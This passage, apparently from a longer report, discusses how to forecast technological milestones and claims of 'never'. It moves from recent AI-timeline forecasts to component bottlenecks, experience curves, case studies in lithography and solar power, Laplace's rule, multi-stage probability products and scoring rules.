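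The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until then, the author with the earliest forecast had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

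Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

A result that unlikely is a good reason to distrust the old model, and the forecasters do. But their new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near 1.3 would make the result much less unexpected. It will also be hard to check whether the milestone has been reached, because it describes a choice that no company is likely to face.

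Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics persuaded him. He describes models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won Olympiad gold in 2025 and solved a problem with a million-dollar prize in 2026. (He makes the climb look a little steeper than it was, since Google DeepMind had already reached the silver standard at the 2024 Olympiad.)

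Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. He argues that a company wants a training method that works better, whether or not anyone understands why, and that trying huge numbers of well-defined ideas is a good way to find one. This is plausible for the daily work of an AI laboratory, but it is weaker support for his forecast about every field, because in many fields nobody can check an answer as quickly as a computer can check a proof.

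*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records an argument between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and an AI Futures Project author about what happens if better AI speeds up AI research while the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. In the fast scenario, each software improvement helps produce the next, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil expects slower progress. He thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is too thin and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while his opponent gives it more than 50%.

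Erdil gives even odds that all work will be automated by 2040, so his forecast is far from "never" and from the 2023 argument that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. High test scores alone would not refute his forecast. Epoch AI uses him as an example of someone who can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect a long wait for full automation, because he doubts that the tests measure what a job requires.

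Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These would be large advances, but they would not settle the argument. A company that handed nearly all its research to AI without adding chips would provide better evidence. If its progress then sped up only modestly, Erdil would have been right about the main point, even if the handover came as early as 2027.

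## Measuring progress that is steady in its parts and uneven in its results

Erdil and his opponent disagree partly about a bottleneck, the supply of chips and data. Most hard engineering goals have bottlenecks too. A machine that needs several components won't work until the last of them is good enough, so people who watch only whether the machine works see years of failure and then a sudden success.

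Suppose Varenia's jet engine needs five components. Engineers score each component on a scale where 100 is just good enough for a full-power run, and each score rises by a fixed number of points a year.

| Component | Score at the start | Gain per year | Reaches 100 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 79 | 7 | year 3 |
| Compressor | 70 | 6 | year 5 |
| Combustor | 76 | 4 | year 6 |
| Fuel control | 60 | 5 | year 8 |
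| Turbine blades | 30 | 5 | year 14 |

The engine fails its annual test thirteen times and passes in year 14, so the columnist who wrote "never" looks right for thirteen years. Anyone with the blade scores could have predicted the date. In year 8 the blades score 70 and gain 5 points a year, so the remaining 30 points will take six years.

In the same year, four components are ready and the average score, with each score capped at 100, is 94. The program looks almost finished, although six of its fourteen years remain. Spending more on bearings would not help, but doubling the yearly gain on blades from then on would bring success forward to year 11. Buying blades abroad would bring it forward to year 8, so the date depends heavily on whether the claim allows outside help.

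Programs often have several slow components. If each of five components has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the engine will probably run because five specialists each say that their component will probably be ready.

Steady improvement in airplanes led to a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes got faster every year, but they couldn't break the Atlantic record until they could also fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, took around 16 hours, at about four times the best liner's speed.

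Sending a weapon from Moscow to New York took about 14 hours before long-range missiles and 24 minutes with them. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to be extremely fast to go that far, so Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the drop.

### Two rules for extending a trend

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extended a short line of data on the number of components in a chip. He predicted a thousandfold increase in ten years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

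cost after t years = cost today × e^(−mt)

Here m is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, replaces time with experience:

cost = B × (total units made so far)^(−w)

B and w are constants that forecasters estimate from past data. If w is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. A turbine blade that costs $100 when Varenia has made 1,000 of them will cost $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and the two laws give the same forecast. The forecasts differ if total production starts growing faster or slower than that. If Varenia stops making blades, for example, the cost stays the same under Wright's law but keeps falling under Moore's.

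Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available by then and forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close because production of nearly everything in the sample had grown exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The data therefore can't show that extra orders would make a technology cheaper, even though people often read Wright's law that way.

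Errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why. They assumed that each year's percentage change in cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shocks. In the simplest version of their model, the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows in proportion to

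h + h²/n

where h is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h comes from shocks that pile up. The h²/n comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, which matters more each year. With five past changes, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error (the square root) roughly triples. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to 45.

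Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time about as expected, but squared errors were around twice as large as the simple version of the model predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore apply to technologies that are already improving and don't help predict when a stagnant one will start to improve. They also judged improvement from each technology's whole record, so they could have excluded one that improved early and then got worse, which would make the method look more accurate than it is. They report that changing the selection made little difference.

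They also forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 to reach $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030, and they saw only about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be above the 2013 level. By 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10, though a glut had forced many to sell at a loss.

Experts have often done worse than these formulas. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In 2021 Meng and colleagues checked experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, against actual costs in 2019. The formulas' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the true cost much more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every case.

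### The end of optical lithography, predicted since 1977

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how industry experts began in 1977 to predict that this method, optical lithography, would soon reach its limit and give way to X-rays or electron beams. They relied on a sound formula from optics:

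smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k depends on the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process. The table gives the experts' values and what engineers had achieved when Henderson wrote. Sizes are in microns (thousandths of a millimeter).

| | Experts, about 1978 | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest practical wavelength | 0.24 | 0.24 |
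| Largest usable numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| k | 1.0 | 0.8 in factories, 0.5 in laboratories |
| Smallest feature these values allow | 1.44 | 0.38 in factories, 0.24 in laboratories |

The limit became up to six times finer with no change in the wavelength. This was partly because the figure of 0.167 depended on what chipmakers needed. A wider lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller distance above and below the wafer, and chipmakers wanted that distance to be three times the size of the smallest feature. The ratio is 0.5 divided by the aperture, so a ratio of three requires an aperture of 0.167. Chipmakers then learned to control focus so well that a ratio of one was enough, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon also made lenses that had seemed impractical, and better resists and process control lowered k.

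Henderson concludes that the experts mistook the current performance of components and users for absolute limits. By the time she wrote, they had moved their predicted limit for optical lithography to about 0.2 microns and expected the technology to lose its lead within three to four years.

That forecast failed too. Engineers moved to a wavelength of 0.193 microns, put water between the lens and the wafer, and printed features of about 0.04 microns. That was close to a hard limit, because k cannot go below 0.25 when a single exposure prints a dense pattern of lines. They got around the limit by splitting each pattern over several exposures. This was expensive, and a writer for Semiconductor Digest thought Moore's law had been "on life support" ever since. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, entered mass production only in 2019.

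The rival methods had their own bottlenecks. The engineer Fabian Pease recalls that electron beams could draw lines finer than 0.1 microns in 1960, decades before light could. But they drew each pattern point by point. According to Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, their supporters hoped for 30 wafers an hour when three was a good rate. X-ray machines needed masks with features as fine as the finished circuit's, while the features on optical masks could be five times larger. According to the same history, no resist existed for shorter-wavelength light, but some companies assumed someone else would supply one if they built the machine.

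Someone who saw the electron-beam record in 1960 could have predicted the end of optical lithography based on one excellent component. Henderson studied optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so her case can't be used to estimate how often predicted limits fail. But forecasters can take a practical test from it, which is to list every number that goes into a stated limit and check which ones have been changing.

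### Solar power that kept beating the forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated the growth of solar power for years. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) puts the total above 3,000 gigawatts by early 2026.

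Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, despite the pandemic, and almost 600 in 2024.

Many of these forecasts had yearly installations leveling off near their current level, even though installations were growing fast. Such a forecast can seem to confirm itself. Under Wright's law, a forecaster who expects flat sales will also expect prices to fall slowly, and that looks like a good reason to expect flat sales.

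The IEA's defenders reply that many of its long-range figures are scenarios, which show what would happen under stated policies. Governments later adopted stronger policies, which explains part of the gap, but readers who took the scenarios for predictions were still mistaken.

Recent figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe look quite different from the earlier boom:

| Year | Gigawatts installed | Change from the year before |
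|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | +85% |
| 2024 | 595 | +32% |
| 2025 | 664 | +12% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 612 | −8% |

The forecast for 2026 comes from pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*, which attributes the decline mainly to a 24% drop in China after policy changes there. A forecaster who had learned from the IEA's record to extend the growth rate instead would have done badly, because repeating the 32% growth of 2024 would have given 785 gigawatts in 2025.

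The IEA itself counted 605 gigawatts for 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). It had predicted nearly 600 that October, but a prediction made so late in the year was hardly a test of its forecasting. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026) reports that the agency's newest forecast is 3,600 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031. This averages 600 a year, so the agency is again predicting roughly flat installations.

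There is better evidence for a flat-line forecast this time, because growth has slowed for two years and the industry's own association expects a fall. The forecast is reasonable for 2027 but riskier for 2031. Sources also differ on how unusual the fall would be. SolarPower Europe calls it the first in over two decades, while the data company GlobalData, in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), calls it the first since 2018 and expects a recovery from 2027.

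### Trends that did stop

The computer scientists Bell and Gray (1997) wrote in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* that processor speed was growing by 60% a year. At that rate, computers would be 10 billion times more powerful by 2047, though Bell and Gray thought it safe to predict only a factor of 100,000. Part of the growth came from clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chips rose about 40% a year, from 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004. In 2024, the fastest could briefly reach 6.2 billion.

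Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. A chip's power use grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so faster chips stayed cool enough. At around one volt, transistors began to leak too much current for this to continue. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that on current trends chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and chipmakers used them to put several processors on each chip. A forecast of continued improvement was therefore right for computers overall but wrong for clock speed.

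Airliners went from roughly 100 miles an hour in the 1920s to nearly 600 with the Boeing 707 in 1958, and most of today's fly no faster. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so each extra mile an hour takes more fuel. Concorde showed that airliners could fly at twice the speed of sound, but its poor sales were an early sign that supersonic airliners would not become common. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in 1973, three years before it carried its first paying passengers. Only the British and French national airlines ever bought any, and they retired them in 2003.

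In both cases, the heat or fuel use added by the next step was rising faster than the step's value. Such increases alone are a poor guide to when progress will stop, though. Bell and Gray noted in 1997 that the price of a chip factory seemed to double every three years, but chips kept improving for decades because enough people bought them to pay for the factories.

### Components that jump

This account so far assumes that components improve steadily. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, tested that assumption by looking for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. They found ten events that each clearly brought at least a century of progress at the previous rate.

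Some of these jumps, like the Atlantic flight, happened when steadily improving components crossed a threshold. In others, the underlying components also improved suddenly. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance, are a similar case. After their discovery in 1911, researchers slowly found ones that worked at higher temperatures, but physicists understood the standard theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers found a new family of superconductors, and by the next year one worked above 90 kelvin, a jump that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from earlier progress.

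Large jumps were rare, at about one per thousand years of each trend's history. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2% chance of a large jump over twenty years. The chance could be lower for an ordinary trend, because the group picked many of its trends because it suspected they contained jumps. It could also be higher for modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800.

The rate of progress often changes after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had sharp changes in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Faster progress is therefore a serious possibility after a sudden advance. But nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years. The steamship Great Eastern was several times heavier than any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

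Computer chess shows how steady progress can look sudden. In Grace's data, programs' playing strength rose so evenly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Most people noticed only Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997.

### What to track

For a claim like the one about Varenia's engine, a forecaster can follow four kinds of evidence besides the headline milestone:

- **Component measures.** For each component, divide the remaining shortfall by the yearly gain. The longest time sets the earliest likely date, unless the country can buy that component or design the engine to do without it.
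- **Spending.** Money already spent on plant and materials says more than an announced budget. Bulk orders can reveal the scale of a secret program, as the calcium from Bitterfeld did.
- **Trained people.** An institute that had twelve turbine specialists and now has two hundred can run more tests at once. Training takes years, so a hiring campaign today may not speed up the work until much later.
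- **Prototypes.** A test that ends in failure after nine minutes is progress if the last one failed after two. The cause of failure also matters, because the same broken blade in five tests running points to the bottleneck.

Some components have no trend to measure because nobody knows how to make them work. Bell and Gray admit that Bell's forecasts were usually too cautious for hardware and too optimistic for software, such as speech recognition. Hardware makers could keep improving a known method, while speech recognition also needed methods nobody had found yet. Years of effort and spending on such a component are weak evidence of when it will work.

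Developers tend to publicize their best components and seldom publish figures for their worst, so the component that will determine when the capability arrives is often the hardest for outsiders to assess. If Varenia releases test results for its compressor, combustor, bearings and fuel control every spring but never mentions the blades, a forecaster should ask about the blades first.

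## Turning "never" into dated probabilities and scoring them

A forecaster who cannot find out how the turbine blades are coming along still needs a number. One way to get it is to estimate the annual chance, the probability that a country or technology reaches a milestone in a given year if it has not reached it before. If this chance is p every year, the probability of one year without success is 1 − p, and the probability of T such years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The cumulative probability, meaning the chance of success at any time within T years, is therefore

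1 − (1 − p)^T

| Annual chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% | 92% |

A 2% annual chance sounds close to "never", but it makes success more likely than not within 50 years. Someone who is 95% sure that something will not happen within 50 years is claiming an annual chance of about 0.1%.

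The formula also converts a base rate from one period to another. In the invented jet-engine example, 40% of the countries that tried had a certified engine within 25 years, or about 2% a year. If Varenia begins a serious attempt in January 2027 and resembles those countries, it has about a 25% chance of a certified engine by the end of 2040. This is probably a little high, since no country certifies an engine in its first few years. If the chance is zero for the first five years and constant after that, the same base rate implies about 2.5% a year for the remaining years, and the chance by the end of 2040 falls to about 20%.

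### Do people raise their estimates enough?

Tetlock and colleagues, whose nuclear forecasts ran up to 25 years, also checked whether their participants' answers for different periods were consistent. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a century is 63%. The researchers had in mind two errors, adding the annual chances to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%.

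The participants did better than either shortcut. On average, they raised their forecasts by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years, and by another 8 between 10 and 25. But most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised that figure too little for the longer periods. If the risk stays constant, someone who says 20% for five years should say 36% for ten and 67% for 25. The researchers suspect that people stay too close to their first number. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the formula.

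This failure did less harm to accuracy than one might expect. Participants in the study also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions, of which 4 happened within 5 years and 9 within 25. Compounding the five-year rate of 10% would have given 41% for 25 years, but the actual rate was 23%, and their average forecast was about 20%. On nuclear weapons, their average 25-year forecast was 6 percentage points too high.

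One likely reason is that any list mixes risky cases with safe ones. Suppose half the borders on a list have a 20% chance of changing every five years and the other half have no chance. The five-year rate for the whole list is 10%, from which the formula gives a 25-year rate of 41%. The actual 25-year rate is 34%, because the risky borders tend to change early and the safe ones never do. The formula is correct for a single case with a known annual chance, but it gives too high a figure when a forecaster applies it to the average of a mixed group.

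For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking people whether the event will ever happen and, if it does, by what dates it will be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. This suits claims of "never" because people can express doubt about whether something will happen separately from doubt about when.

### What years of failure show

Usually nobody knows the annual chance, and each year of failure is some evidence that it is low. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation. If people have tried for n years without success, the chance that they succeed within the next m years is

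m ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 20 years of failure, this formula gives a 20 ÷ 41, or about 49%, chance of success in the next 20 years. It comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure. After n failures, the rule puts the chance of another failure at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so the chance of 20 more is 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 40/41. This simplifies to 21/41, leaving a 20/41 chance of success.

The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, that people were really trying in every year counted, and that every annual chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first attempt. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the last assumption is a poor one for hard projects. It implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten.

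Davidson was estimating when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. Counting from 1956, when AI research became a field, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance between 2020 and 2036. Davidson replaces the 50% for the first year with a lower figure taken from comparable cases. If that figure is 1 in N, the formula in his main version becomes

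m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For any N, the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is even, so a forecaster can choose N by estimating how long half of such projects would take to succeed.

| Chance in the first year | Within the first 10 years | Within the next 20 years, after 20 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 49% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 22% |
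| 1 in 100 | 9% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 6% |

Davidson looked for a suitable figure in several reference classes, including the main goals of scientific fields and well-known mathematical conjectures, though he calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in research effort instead of calendar years raised this to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%.

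Davidson concludes that decades of failure to reach a goal should change a forecast little if success in any one year always looked unlikely, because failure was then to be expected. In his main version, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The same reasoning applies to many claims of "never", because people often cite past failures as evidence that a goal must be far off. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely needs a reason that would have been just as good before the work began.

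Forecasters can also disagree about when to start counting. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, Davidson's figure for AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when computers comparable in power to the brain became affordable, and 8.9% if it starts in 1956. Someone could argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since then, which would lower the figure to 0.22%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the figure rises to between 4% and 5%. For Varenia's engine, the count should probably start when the program first had a test stand and a budget, rather than when a ministry first mentioned engines.

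In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader objects that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and calls the whole approach useless. Forecasters can answer part of this objection by first fixing the chance for a longer period, such as 20 years, and working back from there. Switching from years to months then hardly matters, whereas it would raise Laplace's figure for the first decade from 91% to 99%. The more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores all evidence about how close people are to the goal, so it is most useful when progress can't be measured. Forecasters who look at what AI systems can now do give much higher figures than his 8%.

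### Leaving room for a hard limit

All these formulas imply that success will come eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster who thinks there may be a hard limit can give that possibility its own probability.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is impossible and, if it is possible, a 3% chance of success each year. Of 100 such technologies, 20 are impossible and 80 are possible. After 30 years, about 48 of the 80 have succeeded and 32 have not. That leaves 52 technologies that have not succeeded, of which 20 are impossible, so the probability that any one of them is impossible has risen from 20% to about 38%. Its chance of success in the next 20 years is 28%, while a forecaster who had ruled out impossibility would put it at 46%.

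If a possible technology had a 0.1% chance of being achieved each year instead of 3%, thirty years of failure would raise the probability of a hard limit only from 20% to about 20.5%. For Varenia's engine, the probability of a hard limit is zero from the start, since other countries already make jet engines.

### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters reach a very low probability by listing all the conditions that must be met. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

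| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
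| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their low figure comes from uncertainty about many steps, not from confidence that any one of them will fail. They also stress that their definition is strict. An AI that was smarter than people but expensive, or cheap but unable to do physical work, would not count. They expect stunning progress in AI and give much higher odds for the years after 2043.

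A product of ten probabilities almost always comes out low. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Few people could say whether a step deserves 60% or 80%, but using 80% instead of 60% for all ten steps makes the result 18 times higher.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains how this kind of calculation can go wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

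Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances in the fifth should be higher. Arbital suggests that people find it hard to revise their views enough in response to a success they have only imagined. Some steps may also be avoidable. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to face Silver's sixth stage. People also tend to give each step a middling probability, so a skeptic can push the combined probability towards zero by adding steps.

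A shared cause can greatly change the chance that several components will all be ready. Suppose Varenia needs three new components, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is 12.5%. Now suppose they all depend on the same funding, which has a 50% chance of coming. Each component has a 90% chance with the funding and a 10% chance without it. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is now 36.5%. The correct multiplication is 50% × 82% × 89%, because each success makes it more likely that the funding came.

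An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake, raising a forecast by listing more routes to the capability. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works, but that figure is too high if the same missing alloy would block all five.

In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic argued that some of the ten conditions are not separate steps, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can manage with worse robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each one to be above its own average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

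The critic also objected to treating wars and pandemics as steps, since they mostly cause delay. The reply was that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and that each of the ten probabilities already assumes the earlier steps succeed. That assumption doesn't fully answer the critic. If AGI could arrive without one of the steps, multiplying the probabilities leaves out those cases and gives too low a result, however carefully each probability was chosen.

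Both sides thought their main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI takes over most research, it could simultaneously make several of the later conditions easier to meet, just as funding did for the three components. AI has since taken on a growing share of that research, which makes 0.4% look too low. Nobody can score the forecast until 2043 unless such AI arrives sooner.

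A very small product also leaves out the chance that the list is wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gives a probability of 0.4% and 10% confident in a rival model that gives 30%. The combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.4%, and 3 percentage points of that come from the rival model.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) traces this criticism to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes as advising people never to use the method. That advice goes too far, because the multiplication rule is correct and people who skip it often make the opposite error of assuming that an engine is likely to work because each of its five components is. Trump's nomination is also a single case that became famous because the forecast failed, and even by Arbital's account, a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015.

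Describing a goal in more detail should not by itself make it much less likely. Davidson compared a model in which AGI is a single achievement with one in which it needs 100 independent ones, and set both to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% in the first model to 6.9% in the second, because the second puts less of the chance in the earliest years and assumes nothing about how many achievements are still missing. If a forecast drops sharply when someone splits one step into three, the probabilities given to the new steps are probably too low.

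### Scoring the forecasts

A forecaster with dated probabilities can score them when the dates arrive. The Brier score, which Friedman used in his survey of officials, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
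|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, but the rules treat "never" very differently. Suppose someone believes an event has a 10% chance and says 0%. Their expected Brier score is 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 they would expect from saying 10%. Their expected logarithmic score is infinite, because if an event they called impossible happens, the penalty outweighs any number of correct answers.

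The Brier score is just as lenient on real data. On Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year nuclear questions, always answering 0% would have scored 0.12, compared with 0.10 for always giving the true base rate. For the logarithmic score, the researchers counted each 0% as 1%. Without that change, everyone who gave Pakistan 0% would have received an infinitely bad score.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes. In 1997, nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5%, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, the specialists' average logarithmic score would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63, where lower is better.

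The logarithmic score also shows how rare an event has to be to justify a very low forecast. A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% improves their score by 0.009 each time the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.3 each time it does. The lower forecast therefore improves the average score only if such events happen less than about once in 256 cases.

### Why short-dated questions usually end in "no"

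Most questions about whether something new will happen by a nearby date end in "no". In Tetlock's tournament the status quo held in about 70% of cases, and it holds more often when the possible change is large. Five years after the nuclear forecasts of 1988 and 1997, the answer was still "no" for 41 of the 42 entries, and after 25 years it was still "no" for 37. Most of the border questions also ended in "no".

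The main reason is that a short period leaves less time for change. If the annual chance is 2%, the chance in any three months is about 0.5%. News also tends to make change look closer than it is. A question about Varenia's engine is most likely to appear on a prediction market just after a successful test, when people are excited, but certification may still need years of further tests. The wording matters too, since the status quo answer to "Will Varenia's engine program still be running in June?" is "yes".

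A forecaster should start with a low probability on a question that closes within months, and raise it only for a specific reason, such as a scheduled test. But a run of correct "no" answers is poor evidence for "never". If the annual chance of success is 2%, someone who answers "not this year" every year for 20 years still has a 67% chance of being right every time. Even 34 years without success would be only about twice as likely under "never" as under a 2% annual chance.

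### When to change the number

As long as a predicted event hasn't happened, the probability that it will happen by a fixed date should fall as the date approaches, while the probability that it will happen within a period of constant length should fall much more slowly. This table continues the example of the technology that has a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, a 3% chance of being achieved each year, starting at the end of 2026.

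| If there is no success by the end of | Probability of a hard limit | Success by the end of 2050 | Success within the next 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 41% | 41% |
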